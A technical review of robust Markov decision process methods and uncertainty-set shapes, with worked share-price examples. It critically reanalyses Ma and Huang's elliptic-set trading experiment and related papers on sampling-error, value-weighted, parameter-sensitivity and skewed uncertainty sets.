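For other norms and more foci, Ma and Huang give an implicit solution, which describes the worst perturbation as the answer to another minimisation problem. They use one multiplier, μ, for the sum-to-zero condition and another, λ, for the bound on the summed distances. For suitable values of both, the worst perturbation minimises

Σ (v(s′) + μ) u(s′) + λ ( ‖u − f₁‖p + … + ‖u − f_N‖p )

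This is a standard result about Lagrange multipliers and is correct, but if several perturbations tie for the minimum, the program must choose one whose summed distances equal B.

The appendix sets λ equal to ‖v + μ‖q, which is correct for one focus but not in general. In the three-price example with p = 2, foci 0 and d and B = 0.2, this makes λ about 5.66, twice the correct value. The minimum is then at u = 0 for the trader who gains from a rise and at u = d for the one who must buy more, which gives penalties of 0 and 0.8 instead of 0.17 and 0.97. Ma and Huang's solution for p = 1 includes the missing factor of one half, so the two results in the appendix are inconsistent.

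Hölder's inequality gives a simpler route that avoids these multipliers. We split the list v − m into N lists w₁, …, w_N that add up to it, one for each focus. For any u in the set,

−u·v = Σ wᵢ·(fᵢ − u) − Σ wᵢ·fᵢ ≤ B max ‖wᵢ‖q − Σ wᵢ·fᵢ

where the sums and the maximum run over the foci. Every choice of m and every way of splitting the list therefore gives an upper limit on the penalty. If some perturbation has summed distances strictly below B, the lowest of these limits equals the penalty. With one focus at zero, there is nothing to split and the limit is the norm-ball penalty. With more foci, finding the best split is a convex optimisation problem, which a program can solve reliably but not in a single pass. Ma and Huang themselves describe solving such a problem at every update as slightly impractical.

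Additional foci can produce shapes that aren't point-symmetric. For example, if two of three foci are at zero and the third is at d, distance from the nominal model counts double. With p = 2 and B equal to twice the length of d, the set is egg-shaped and reaches d on one side and −d/3 on the other. The robust value of buying is 5.73 for the trader who gains from a rise and 5.2 for the one who must buy more. Unlike the ellipse, this set gives some protection against a move in the wrong direction without extending beyond the expected shift.

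### Learning the robust value from samples

Ma and Huang use the worst perturbation in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a policy from experience. The program keeps an estimate V(s) for each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state it just left a small fraction η of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

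In the robust version, the program repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses an action with the policy and draws the next state from the nominal model.
2. It computes the worst perturbation u* for that state and action from the foci, the bound B and the current estimates.
3. It makes the ordinary update and adds ηγ(u*·V), which is −ηγ times the penalty.

The complete update is

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s) ] + ηγ (u*·V)

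Suppose the trader who gains from a rise currently values buying at 5.5, η is 0.1 and the price goes up. Without discounting, the ordinary update raises the estimate to 5.95. The penalty for the ellipse with B = 0.2 is 0.17, which is multiplied by η and lowers the estimate to about 5.93. Over many steps with a small η, the estimate settles near 6 − 0.17 = 5.83. The program never has to observe the shifted market, but it needs estimates for all possible next states, not only the one it reached.

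Ma and Huang conclude that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K updates, because the rule is the same as ordinary temporal-difference learning in the worst model. Their argument treats this model as fixed, although u* depends on V and can change at every update. Convergence still follows from the robust Bellman equation if the set contains only valid distributions and the program stores a separate value for each state, visits every state often enough and reduces η at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, the right-hand side of the equation multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. The speed of convergence would need a separate proof.

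## How can the shape of the set be chosen?

The analyst must supply the axis lengths, centre and direction used in the formulas for ellipsoids, shifted sets and one-sided sets. These can be based on sampling error, the values of the next states, the policy's sensitivity to a simulator's parameters, or skewed data. Most of these methods only make the set larger along some directions than others, so it is still point-symmetric.

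| Source of the shape | What the analyst needs | Guarantee | Kind of asymmetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling error | Counts of observed transitions | The set contains the true model with a chosen probability | Unequal sizes, unless the analyst adds a directional model |
| Value function | Counts and an estimate of the next states' values | The return is at least the computed value, with a chosen probability | Unequal sizes, or a centre moved towards lower values |
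| Sensitivity to parameters | A model and a value function that can be differentiated | None of a statistical kind | Unequal sizes |
| Skewed data | The distribution of several independent disturbances | A total loss stays below a limit with a chosen probability | Unequal reach in opposite directions |

### Sampling error

Suppose the analyst has observed N transitions from one state and action, and n(s′) of them led to next state s′. The log-likelihood of a model P is Σ n(s′) log P(s′). It measures how well P explains the data and is highest at the observed frequencies, P₀(s′) = n(s′)/N. For a small perturbation u, a second-order approximation makes the log-likelihood fall by (N/2) Σ u(s′)²/P₀(s′). Keeping only the models for which this fall is small gives the set

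Σ u(s′)² / P₀(s′) ≤ c/N

For 95% confidence, c is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of next states. With three next states, c is 5.99. Nilim and El Ghaoui used this approximation in 2005.

The set is an ellipsoid centred on the nominal model, and its penalty is √(c/N) times the standard deviation of the next-step value under that model. In the share-price example with 75 observations, the ellipse passes almost exactly through d and −d, and the penalty is again 0.8 for both the trader who gains from a rise and the one who must buy more. For the trader who profits if the price stays flat, the penalty is 1.13, compared with 0.92 for the ball, because the estimated probability of a flat price has the largest sampling error.

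With 300 observations, the ellipse is half as long and no longer contains d, so a policy trained with it is less protected against the effect of the trader's own orders.

Schnitzer and colleagues use sampling error in a different way, for models in which several transitions depend on the same unknown quantities. One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. The chance of a successful transmission varies with the rover's position, but it always depends on the same channel reliabilities. Their method has four steps:

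1. The analyst writes each transition probability as an expression in the unknown parameters, and pools the counts of transitions that have the same expression.
2. A program computes a confidence interval for each distinct expression. If the whole model should be right with probability 1 − δ, each interval may fail with probability δ divided by the number of unknown expressions.
3. The program keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once.
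4. It converts the remaining region into a rectangular set and computes the robust policy.

The third step can narrow the intervals without more data. Suppose one transition has probability θ, another has probability 1 − θ, and the data give both the interval [0.4, 0.7]. Since 1 − θ is at least 0.4, θ is at most 0.6. The same reasoning applies to 1 − θ, so both intervals shrink to [0.4, 0.6].

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ if the expressions are right. The set is empty if no parameter values satisfy all the intervals. When the expressions are right, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty set is evidence that they are wrong.

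The tests used 100,000 simulated trajectories per task and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives the lowest and highest values that each set allows for the true model's optimal policy, so a narrower range is better. The values are success probabilities for the first two tasks and the rover task, money for the betting game, and cost for the customer task.

| Task | Separate intervals | Intervals narrowed through shared parameters | Intervals from an ellipsoid |
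| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding another aircraft, smallest grid | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.710 to 0.780 |
| Avoiding another aircraft, largest grid | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.768 to 0.844 |
| Mars rover, smallest grid | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | 0.476 to 0.525 |
| Betting game, 100 rounds | 16.5 to 162 | 41.8 to 47.7 | 40.9 to 49.5 |
| Keeping a customer engaged, 100 levels | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 35.6 to 53.2 |

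The ellipsoid in the last column comes from a least-squares estimate of the parameters, not from the likelihood approximation above. It is narrow along combinations of parameters that the data determine well and wide along the others. Schnitzer and colleagues' own sets are tighter in most of their results but not on the largest aircraft grid, although they conclude that this holds consistently. In the customer task, the ellipsoid did worse than even separate intervals. When the ellipsoid was not converted to intervals, every task exceeded the two-hour time limit, because each update had to solve an optimisation problem for every state and action.

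These methods don't create a directional set by themselves, but the parametric form lets an analyst add one. In the share-price example, the analyst can write the probabilities after a purchase as

"up" = 0.25 + 0.1θ, "flat" = 0.5, "down" = 0.25 − 0.1θ, with θ between 0 and 1

The set is then the line segment from the nominal model to d, which is one-sided. Data on the trader's own past purchases can narrow it. If the data put the probability of "up" between 0.28 and 0.40 and that of "down" between 0.10 and 0.20, then θ must be at least 0.5, and the set becomes the half of the segment farther from the nominal model. Buying now then has a robust value of 6.4 for the trader who gains from a rise and 5.2 for the one who must buy more. The limit θ ≥ 0, which excludes −d, is the analyst's assumption and does not come from the data. If the data instead put the probability of "up" between 0.15 and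 0.22, no permitted θ would fit, and the analyst could tell from the empty set that the assumption was wrong.

### Covering the true model or guaranteeing the return

A set that contains the true model with 95% probability gives a valid lower bound on the return of every policy at once. The analyst will use only one policy, so the guarantee doesn't require a valid bound for every policy. Petrik and Russell call an estimate of a policy's return safe if, with the chosen probability, the true return is at least as high.

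Let v̂ be the robust value function of the chosen policy and P* the true model. The estimate is safe if, for every state and the action that the policy takes there,

min over P in the set of Σ P(s′) v̂(s′) ≤ Σ P*(s′) v̂(s′)

The set may therefore leave out the true model, as long as it contains some model that is at least as bad for these particular values. Even then, v̂ cannot be higher than the policy's true value. The left-hand side determines v̂ through the robust Bellman equation, so if the inequality holds, applying the true model's ordinary Bellman equation to v̂ cannot lower it. Further applications cannot lower it either, and the results approach the policy's true value.

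In the share-price example with 75 observations, the expected next-step value for the trader who gains from a rise is estimated at 6, with a standard error of about 0.33. The true value has a 95% chance of being above 6 − 1.645 × 0.33, or about 5.46. Covering the true model with the likelihood ellipse gives a lower bound of only 5.2. With 101 next states, the penalty needed to cover the true model is 6.8 times the penalty needed to guarantee the return for one value function, because the ellipsoid has to allow for errors in 100 directions.

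A single model that moves 0.067 from "up" to "down" gives the value of 5.46, so it could serve as the whole set for this trader. It would not protect the trader who must buy more, for whom it gives 6.54. The smaller set thus depends on knowing the value function, but the value function depends in turn on the set. Petrik and Russell deal with this circularity by building the two together. Their algorithm, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), starts from a posterior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible models given the data and the analyst's prior beliefs. It proceeds as follows:

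1. Choose an initial value function and put it on a list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, state and action, draw models from the posterior and find the level that the expected next-step value exceeds with the required probability. If there are S states and A actions, this probability is 1 − δ/(SA).
3. For each state and action, build a set that contains, for every candidate, at least one model at or below that candidate's level.
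4. Compute the best robust policy for these sets and its value function.
5. If the sets also meet the condition for this new value function, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The guarantee covers the policy the algorithm returns and is conditional on the data and the prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the guarantee fails even if the computation is accurate.

RSVF can shift the centre of the set, but it does so towards models with a lower value for the policy, not in the direction the environment is likely to move. The trader who gains from a rise would get a set shifted towards falls, the one who must buy more would get a set shifted towards rises, and both would subtract the same 0.54.

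Petrik and Russell also show how much the ordering of the states can save. A common confidence region for the transition probabilities is an ℓ₁ ball of radius

√[ (2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ) ]

where n is the number of observations for the state and action. The factor 2^S appears because the bound has to hold for every subset of the states. If the value is known to rise steadily from one state to the next, S² can replace S·2^S. For 101 states, two actions, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, this reduces the radius from 0.40 to 0.16. (Petrik and Russell describe the size of the original set as growing linearly with the number of states, but because of the square root the radius grows only as √S.)

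Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) object in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* that RSVF works offline with a fixed batch of data, requires too much computation for large problems, and assumes that one fixed model generated all the data. Their method keeps an ℓ₁ ball of fixed radius but recentres it on the average model as new observations arrive. If the program can observe the market after its own purchases, the centre will gradually move towards d. No one needs to specify the direction in advance, but the policy has no extra protection until the program has made enough such purchases.

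### Weighting the next states

A simpler way to use the value function is to keep a norm ball but give each next state its own weight. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, replace the ℓ₁ norm with Σ w(s′)|u(s′)|. The larger a state's weight, the less error the set allows in that state's probability. The weights determine the set's shape, and the limit ψ on the weighted norm determines its size (*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, 2019). Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving ψ, so the weights need a fixed scale.

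For an estimate z of the next states' values, Russel and colleagues state the problem as

maximise over w the minimum of Σ P(s′) z(s′), subject to Σ w(s′)|P(s′) − P₀(s′)| ≤ ψ and Σ w(s′)² = 1

The inner minimum runs over the models P in the set. This problem is hard to solve directly. If we drop the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, the derivation for norm balls gives a lower bound on the minimum:

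Σ P₀(s′) z(s′) − ψ max |z(s′) − m| / w(s′)

Here m is a reference value fixed beforehand, such as the midpoint of the highest and lowest values. The bound is highest when the ratio |z(s′) − m|/w(s′) is the same for every next state, because otherwise moving weight to the state with the largest ratio would lower that ratio. The best weights are therefore proportional to |z(s′) − m|. For the ℓ∞ norm, a sum replaces the maximum, and the best weights are proportional to the cube root of |z(s′) − m|.

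The set thus allows only small errors in the probabilities of very good and very bad next states, and larger errors for states in the middle. In the share-price example, m is 6, so "up" and "down" get equal weights and "flat" gets zero, or in practice a small positive weight, because the definition requires all weights to be positive. Swapping the values of "up" and "down", from (10, 6, 2) to (2, 6, 10), leaves the weights unchanged. The weighted ball is also still point-symmetric, so the method can make the set wider in some directions than in others but cannot make it asymmetric.

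To preserve the guarantee, the program has to recompute ψ after choosing the weights. One method draws models from the posterior, measures each model's weighted distance from the average model, and sets ψ to the 95th percentile of those distances. The next table compares the resulting penalties for the share-price example with 75 observations, using a normal approximation for the sampling errors.

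| Set | 95% guarantee | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₁ ball | contains the true model | 0.99 |
| Likelihood ellipse | contains the true model | 0.80 |
| Weighted ℓ₁ ball | contains the true model | 0.65 |
| Set tailored to one value function | return only | 0.54 |

The weighted ball achieves most of the possible saving while still covering the true model. However, its large allowance for "flat" makes it a poor choice for the trader who profits if the price doesn't change. The weights have to come from the value function of the policy the analyst will use.

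Russel and colleagues tested the weights on RiverSwim, a standard task in which an agent can swim against a current to reach a large reward, or take a small one downstream. With 100 simulated observations per state and action, they obtained the following guaranteed returns:

| Set | Confidence | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₁, Bayesian | 50% | 8,198 | 30,015 |
| ℓ₁, Bayesian | 95% | 2,278 | 21,591 |
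| ℓ∞, Bayesian | 95% | 2,210 | 17,943 |
| ℓ₁, Hoeffding's inequality | 95% | 490 | 655 |
| ℓ∞, Hoeffding's inequality | 95% | 490 | 7,156 |

These are lower bounds that the program computed, not returns that the policies achieved in the true environment. A higher bound might come from the same policy. The rows that use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sampling errors without a prior, also require weights that do not depend on the data. Estimating the values and the transition probabilities from the same observations breaks this condition, and using separate parts of the data for each avoids the problem.

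Russel and colleagues expect the ℓ∞ ball to do better than the ℓ₁ ball when only a few next states differ in value from the rest. Suppose one of 101 next states is worth 5 less than all the others. With 100 observations and 95% confidence for one state and action, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20 and an ℓ₁ radius of 1.21. The ℓ∞ ball can add only 0.20 to the probability of the bad state, while the ℓ₁ ball can add 0.60, so the penalties are about 1.0 and 3.0.

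### Sensitivity to a simulator's parameters

In robotics, the analyst often knows which physical quantities may differ, such as friction or mass, but has no data on how they differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the uncertainty set around a model's parameters instead of its transition probabilities. Their adversarial uncertainty set allows larger changes to the parameters that affect the policy's value most. For each state and action, the program

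1. draws a next state from the nominal model,
2. computes the value of that next state,
3. differentiates this value with respect to each parameter,
4. scales the list of derivatives so that its ordinary length is 1, and
5. builds an ellipsoid around the nominal parameters whose half-axis for each parameter is α times the size of the scaled derivative, where α is a chosen constant.

The paper illustrates this with a particle that moves towards a target. At position (4, 3), the best action is (−0.8, −0.6), and two friction parameters scale its horizontal and vertical parts. The paper gives the half-axes as 0.8α and 0.6α, but its own procedure leads to a narrower ellipse. The value falls by one for each unit of distance from the target, so its derivatives with respect to the friction parameters are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Scaling these to length 1 gives half-axes of about 0.87α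 and 0.49α.

This set and the weighted norm ball use similar information in opposite ways. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik shrink their set where the value is most sensitive to model errors, to get the highest guarantee for a given probability of covering the true model. Zhang and colleagues enlarge theirs in the same places, so that training concentrates on the disturbances that could do most damage. They chose α by raising it until the policy began to do worse in the unperturbed simulator, so their method gives no probability that the real parameters lie in the set.

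The ellipsoid is centred on the nominal parameters, so it can extend further for one parameter than for another, but it extends equally far above and below each nominal value. The signs of the derivatives show whether more or less friction is harmful, but the procedure discards them. Using them would not reduce the penalty, because the analyst would still need to know which way the friction is likely to change.

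The derivation also exaggerates the penalty. It treats the effect of a parameter change as linear, then finds a separate worst change for each possible next state and adds up the results. The penalty should instead use one worst change for all next states, because one set of parameters determines all their probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by adding it to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm for robots and other systems with continuous actions. The agents did not know physical parameters such as friction and mass. For each recorded transition, the program placed a normal distribution around the observed next state and treated its mean as the uncertain parameter. The ellipsoid therefore allowed larger errors in the next-state coordinates that most affected that state's value.

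The six simulated tasks involved a cart and pole, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot. Each agent trained in the unperturbed simulator. The tests varied one of four physical quantities at a time, using 20 values of each and 100 episodes per value. The score at each value was the tenth-percentile return across the episodes, and the final score was the average of these scores over the range. The table gives each method's average rank among the six methods, where 1 is best. The two methods not shown penalise large weights in the neural network instead of using an uncertainty set.

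| Task | No robustness | Fixed ℓ₁ set | Fixed ℓ₂ set | Adversarial set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance the pole | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Swing the pole up | 4.50 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Walker: stand | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Walker: walk | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Four-legged robot: walk | 5.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Four-legged robot: run | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

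The adversarial set ranked first in four tasks. In the walker's walking task, it came second to a penalty on the network's squared weights, which had an average rank of 2.00. It tied for first in the running task. It scored higher than the fixed ℓ₂ set in 19 of the 24 combinations of task and physical quantity, though often by less than the reported uncertainty. The clearest gain was for the four-legged robot walking under varied ground friction, where the adversarial set scored 970 out of 1,000 and the ℓ₂ set scored 768.

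These comparisons do not isolate the effect of shape. With the same α, the ellipsoid lies inside the ℓ₂ ball, because no scaled derivative exceeds 1. But Zhang and colleagues tuned α separately for each method. In the walking tasks for both the walker and the four-legged robot, the adversarial set used an α five times as large as the ℓ₂ set's, so the gain could come partly from a larger set. In the pole swing-up task, α was the same for both sets, and the adversarial set scored higher for all four quantities, by 6, 34, 0.5 and 38 points.

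In five of the 12 test ranges, the quantity could only rise above its training value. The pole's mass, for example, started at 0.1 and rose to as much as 10. The analyst could have known the direction of these changes, but the set still treated increases and decreases alike. Whether this hurt performance depends on whether the increases were harmful, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

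Zhang and colleagues also ran two policies on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with 50 trials for each policy and task. The policy trained with the adversarial set stood up about as well as in simulation, while the non-robust policy failed. On the walking task, the policy trained with the adversarial set moved all four legs but did much worse than in simulation, and domain randomisation gave better results. Each update with the adversarial set took about 1.5 times as long as a non-robust update.

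### Skewed data

None of the methods above measures whether disturbances are larger in one direction than in the other. Chen, Sim and Sun did so in a 2007 paper on robust optimisation, *A Robust Optimization Perspective on Stochastic Programming*. They describe each uncertain quantity by two numbers instead of one standard deviation. For a disturbance z with mean zero, the forward deviation is

f = the largest value, over all θ > 0, of √( 2 log E[exp(θz)] ) / θ

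The backward deviation b uses −z instead of z. The exponential gives extra weight to large values, so a long upper tail increases f and a long lower tail increases b. For a normal distribution, both equal the standard deviation.

Given independent disturbances z₁, …, zₖ, the set contains the combinations for which

Σ (zⱼ/sⱼ)² ≤ Ω²

where sⱼ is the forward deviation if zⱼ is positive and the backward deviation if it is negative. The set looks like pieces of different ellipsoids joined at the centre. Chen, Sim and Sun also cut it off at any known limits on the individual disturbances. For any loss that is a weighted sum of the disturbances, with weights fixed in advance, the probability that the real loss exceeds the worst loss in the set is at most exp(−Ω²/2). For a 5% limit, Ω is 2.45.

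Suppose our trader makes 100 purchases, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of being noticed by other traders. A purchase shifts the probabilities by d if it is noticed and has no effect otherwise. The average shift is 0.1d, so the disturbance, which is the deviation from this average, is 0.9d with probability 0.1 and −0.1d with probability 0.9. In multiples of d, its standard deviation and backward deviation are both 0.3, but its forward deviation is 0.43 because the rare reactions form a long upper tail.

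Each full shift changes the value of a purchase by 0.8. For 100 purchases with a total nominal value of 600, the results are

| | Gains from a rise | Must buy more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal total | 600 | 600 |
| Effect of the average shift | +8 | −8 |
| Penalty | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Guaranteed total | 602.1 | 583.6 |

A point-symmetric set would have to use the larger deviation in both directions, so it would guarantee only 599.6 to the trader who gains from a rise. The guarantees in both columns are cautious, since the real totals reach them with probabilities of about 99.8% and 99.9%, not just 95%.

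This set also guarantees a bound on the total without containing the true outcome. If nobody notices any of the purchases, every disturbance is −0.1 and the sum in the set's definition is 100 × (0.1/0.3)², or 11.1, which already exceeds the limit Ω² of 6. Each reaction increases the sum further, so no possible outcome lies in the set.

The skew makes the set reach 1.42 times as far in the direction of d as in the opposite direction, whereas an ellipsoid reaches equally far both ways from its centre, even if its axes are unequal. The skewed set still allows some movement both ways around its centre, and the centre also shifts by 0.1d if the analyst estimates the average effect of a purchase. Only the known limits can make the set one-sided. For example, if a purchase can never make a fall more likely, the analyst can exclude all negative multiples of d.

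To use the idea in a robust MDP, an analyst can choose perturbations a₁, …, aₖ whose entries each sum to zero, and let zⱼ scale aⱼ. The worst loss in the next-step value v is then

penalty = Ω √Σ ( sⱼ aⱼ·v )²

where sⱼ is the backward deviation if aⱼ·v is positive and the forward deviation if it is negative. With equal deviations, this is the formula for a centred ellipsoid, and a program can compute it just as quickly. Replacing v by −v now changes the penalty, because it exchanges the forward and backward deviations.

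The deviations are hard to estimate because the forward deviation in the example depends on rare reactions. An analyst with records of only 20 purchases has a 12% chance of seeing no reaction, in which case the data would show neither a shift nor a skew.

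## What did the comparison in simulated trading show?

Ma and Huang trained three kinds of trading agent, one with an elliptic uncertainty set, one with a norm ball and one with no uncertainty set. The agent with the elliptic set did best on every asset. But the experiment doesn't show that the shape of the set was the reason, because each agent has only one result per asset, the ball was too small to matter, and the printed settings for the ellipse describe an empty set.

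### The trading task

The main test covers META and MSFT shares and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents trained on minute-by-minute data from 9 May 2021 to 9 May 2022, in which their orders had no effect on prices. They then traded from 9 June to 9 December 2022 in a simulator that included market impact.

The simulator uses records of individual trades to rebuild the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the remaining shares cost more. In an example with Amazon shares, an order for 100 shares costs $223.95 per share, while an order for 1,000 costs an average of $224.21 per share. Each trade also has a 0.1% fee.

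At each step the agent receives the last 30 values of price, trading volume, implied volatility and its own return, and chooses how large a position to hold. Its reward is the current return divided by volatility, minus a penalty for changing position. All agents use the same neural-network design and the same settings for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.

The uncertainty sets apply only to the execution price, the price at which an order goes through. This price can be one step above the current price, equal to it or one step below, with nominal probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The share-price example uses the same probabilities.

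### The results

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk, and higher is better. The table gives each method's ratio, with the portfolio's largest fall in value from an earlier peak in brackets.

| Asset | Momentum rule | No robustness | Norm ball | Ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| META | −0.95 (4.2%) | 1.74 (11.3%) | −0.28 (13.4%) | 2.48 (9.9%) |
| MSFT | 1.10 (5.3%) | −1.75 (16.9%) | −0.82 (11.2%) | 1.20 (10.1%) |
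| SPY | 1.69 (3.2%) | −1.64 (11.9%) | 0.17 (6.4%) | 1.60 (5.8%) |

The momentum rule involves no learning and is simply a bet that an asset that has recently done well will continue to do so. Ma and Huang claim in the caption to their results that the ellipse consistently has the highest Sharpe ratio, but on SPY the momentum rule scored 1.69 and the ellipse 1.60. The rule may have had an advantage there because it comes from a paper by Zarattini, Aziz and Barbon about trading SPY. It also had the smallest falls in value on all three assets.

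The agents finished with very different amounts of money. The returns imply that each started with about $100,000. On META, the agent with the ellipse finished with $138,011, the non-robust agent with $120,347 and the agent with the ball with $97,103.

Ma and Huang conclude that the ball made its agent too conservative. The falls in portfolio value don't fit this explanation well, because an overcautious agent should take less risk. The agent with the ball had larger falls than the agent with the ellipse on every asset, and the largest of all four methods on META. Too much caution about execution prices could explain this if it made the agent trade too rarely and hold losing positions for too long, but the paper doesn't report how often the agents traded.

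### Was the ball large enough to matter?

Both sets use the ℓ₁ norm and a bound of 0.0001. Within a ball of that radius, at most 0.00005 of probability can move from one execution price to another. In the share-price example, this ball's penalty would be 0.0004, compared with 0.8 for the ball that contains the shift d.

The penalty stays small even when it accumulates. If R is the largest difference in value between the best and worst execution prices at any step, the penalty per step is at most 0.00005R. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so the total penalty over an unlimited future is at most 99 times this, or about 0.5% of R.

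Such a small penalty is very unlikely to explain why the agent with the ball finished $23,000 below the non-robust agent on META and $8,600 above it on SPY. A tiny change early in training can grow and lead to a different policy, but changing the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) could have the same effect.

The way Ma and Huang chose the bound may explain why it is so small. They tried five values, from 0.1 down to 0.00001, and kept the one that performed best in the training period. The training data contain no market impact, so protection against it could not improve a value's result.

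### How much could be due to chance?

Ma and Huang report no error bars to show how much results vary between training runs, and justify this in the conference's checklist by saying that the evaluation environment is deterministic. That removes chance from the test, but training still involves random initial network weights and randomly sampled actions.

If the ball had practically no effect, the agent trained with it and the non-robust agent are effectively two training runs of the same method, and the differences between them give a rough idea of the noise.

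| Asset | Ball and no robustness, difference in Sharpe ratio | Ellipse and ball, difference in Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| META | 2.02 | 2.76 |
| MSFT | 0.93 | 2.02 |
| SPY | 1.81 | 1.43 |

The differences in the first column correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.2 between training runs. This is a crude estimate from three pairs, but it suggests that chance could account for much of the ellipse's advantage.

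The short test period is a separate source of error. If yearly returns have standard deviation σ, the average return over T years has a standard error of about σ/√T. Dividing by σ gives the error in the Sharpe ratio, about 1/√T. For half a year this is about 1.4, assuming the ratios are annualised, as the returns beside them are. The difference between two agents has a standard error of about 2.0 if their returns are unrelated, and less if they tend to rise and fall together. The three assets are not independent tests, since META and MSFT are both part of the index that SPY tracks.

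### Which ellipse did the agent use?

When both sets use the same bound, an ellipse with one focus at zero lies entirely inside the ball, because the ellipse's bound limits the sum of the distances to both foci. Replacing the ball with this ellipse therefore changes both the size and the shape of the set, and the ellipse would be even less able than the ball to affect training.

The ellipse could have a larger effect if both foci were far from zero. For a purchase, the appendix gives one focus as

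(0.1 − 1/3, −1/3, −1/3)

in the order "up", "same" and "down". For a sale it reverses the order. The entries sum to −0.9 instead of zero, and the appendix doesn't give the second focus.

Ma and Huang's theorem for this case requires the bound to exceed the ℓ₁ distance between the foci, so the second focus must be less than 0.0001 from the first. It would then be almost exactly (−0.2333, −0.3333, −0.3333), and its entries would also sum to about −0.9.

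Such a choice meets the theorem's condition but leaves the set empty. The sums of two lists can't differ by more than the ℓ₁ distance between the lists. Every valid perturbation sums to zero, so its ℓ₁ distance from the printed focus is at least 0.9, which is far more than the bound allows, whatever the second focus is.

The printed focus may contain an error, with 1/3 instead of 0.1/3. The amended focus would be (0.0667, −0.0333, −0.0333), which does sum to zero. It adds 0.1 to the probability of "up" and subtracts 0.1/3 from each of the three entries. The second focus must still be within 0.0001 of this one. A focus at zero, which represents no market impact, is 0.133 away and would require a bound more than 1,000 times as large.

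A program can miss these problems because the explicit formula returns a perturbation even when the set is empty. The next table shows what an agent would prepare for when buying, depending on the foci in the code. The third row uses the formula with the multiplier from the appendix and assumes the agent prefers a lower purchase price.

| Foci | Is the set empty? | What the agent prepares for |
| --- | --- | --- |
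| Zero and a shift smaller than 0.0001 | no | almost exactly the nominal model |
| Both at or very near the amended focus | no | an average purchase price 0.1 steps higher |
| Zero and the amended focus | yes | an average purchase price 0.08 steps lower |
| Both at or very near the printed focus | yes | almost no future rewards |

In the second row, the agent in effect trains on a corrected nominal model with almost no robustness around it. The correction is 1,000 times as large as the biggest change the ball allows in the average purchase price. If the code used these foci, the correction could explain the better results, and an ordinary agent trained on the corrected model should do about as well.

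The last row follows from the missing probability. If the three next states have roughly the same value V′, the robust update subtracts 0.9γV′ from the ordinary target of r + γV′. With γ = 0.99, the target becomes r + 0.099V′, so the agent would plan about one step ahead instead of about 100. This could change its trading a great deal and might help in noisy markets, but the effect would be unrelated to the direction of market impact.

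The code would show which case applies, but Ma and Huang gave it to the reviewers and state that it was for review only. The paper's page in the conference proceedings has neither the code nor the reviews.

### Could the direction have helped?

Market impact in this simulator makes purchases more expensive and sales less profitable. The agent's actions change only the execution price, so a purchase does not raise the later market price of the shares it already holds. This puts the agent in the same position as the trader in the share-price example who must buy more at the next price. So excluding the opposite shift, which would make purchases cheaper, can't make the agent's policy less cautious.

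The ball and the ellipse should produce the same policy if they extend equally far in the harmful direction and the agent's value always falls as the purchase price rises.

The agent's estimates might not have this property. The execution price is part of the next state, and the network could associate a higher price with more valuable shares. In that case the opposite shift would look harmful, and excluding it would matter. Ma and Huang don't report the value estimates, so this remains a possibility.

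### The test with larger trades

A second experiment asks whether an agent trained with small trades can cope with large ones. The agents divide their money among five funds: SPY, TLT (long-term US government bonds), GLD (gold), EFA (shares from developed countries outside North America) and VNQ (US property). The training and test periods are the same as before. The measure of robustness is

relative gap = |final value with impact − final value without impact| / initial cash

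The gap rises sharply for the non-robust agent as the amounts grow, but remains small for the agent with the elliptic set, and that agent stays profitable at about $200 million. Ma and Huang concede that their simulator may understate the impact of very large orders, because such orders often cause other institutions to trade in the same direction.

This experiment includes no agent with a norm ball, so it provides no evidence about the shape of the uncertainty set. A small gap can also mean that an agent trades very little, since one that never trades has a gap of zero. Reporting the volume traded would show whether the robust agent trades better or just less.

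### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of shape, a comparison should use sets that protect equally well against the expected harmful shift, which is d in the share-price example. The table uses an ℓ₁ ellipse with foci at zero and d and a bound of 0.24, and each ball is just large enough to contain this ellipse. The values come from the corrected formula.

| Agent | Value of buying if the shift helps | Value of buying if the shift harms |
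| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal model, no robustness | 6 | 6 |
| Nominal model corrected by d, no robustness | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Ball of radius 0.22 around the nominal model | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Ball of radius 0.12 around the nominal model corrected by d/2 | 5.92 | 5.12 |
| Ellipse | 5.92 | 5.12 |

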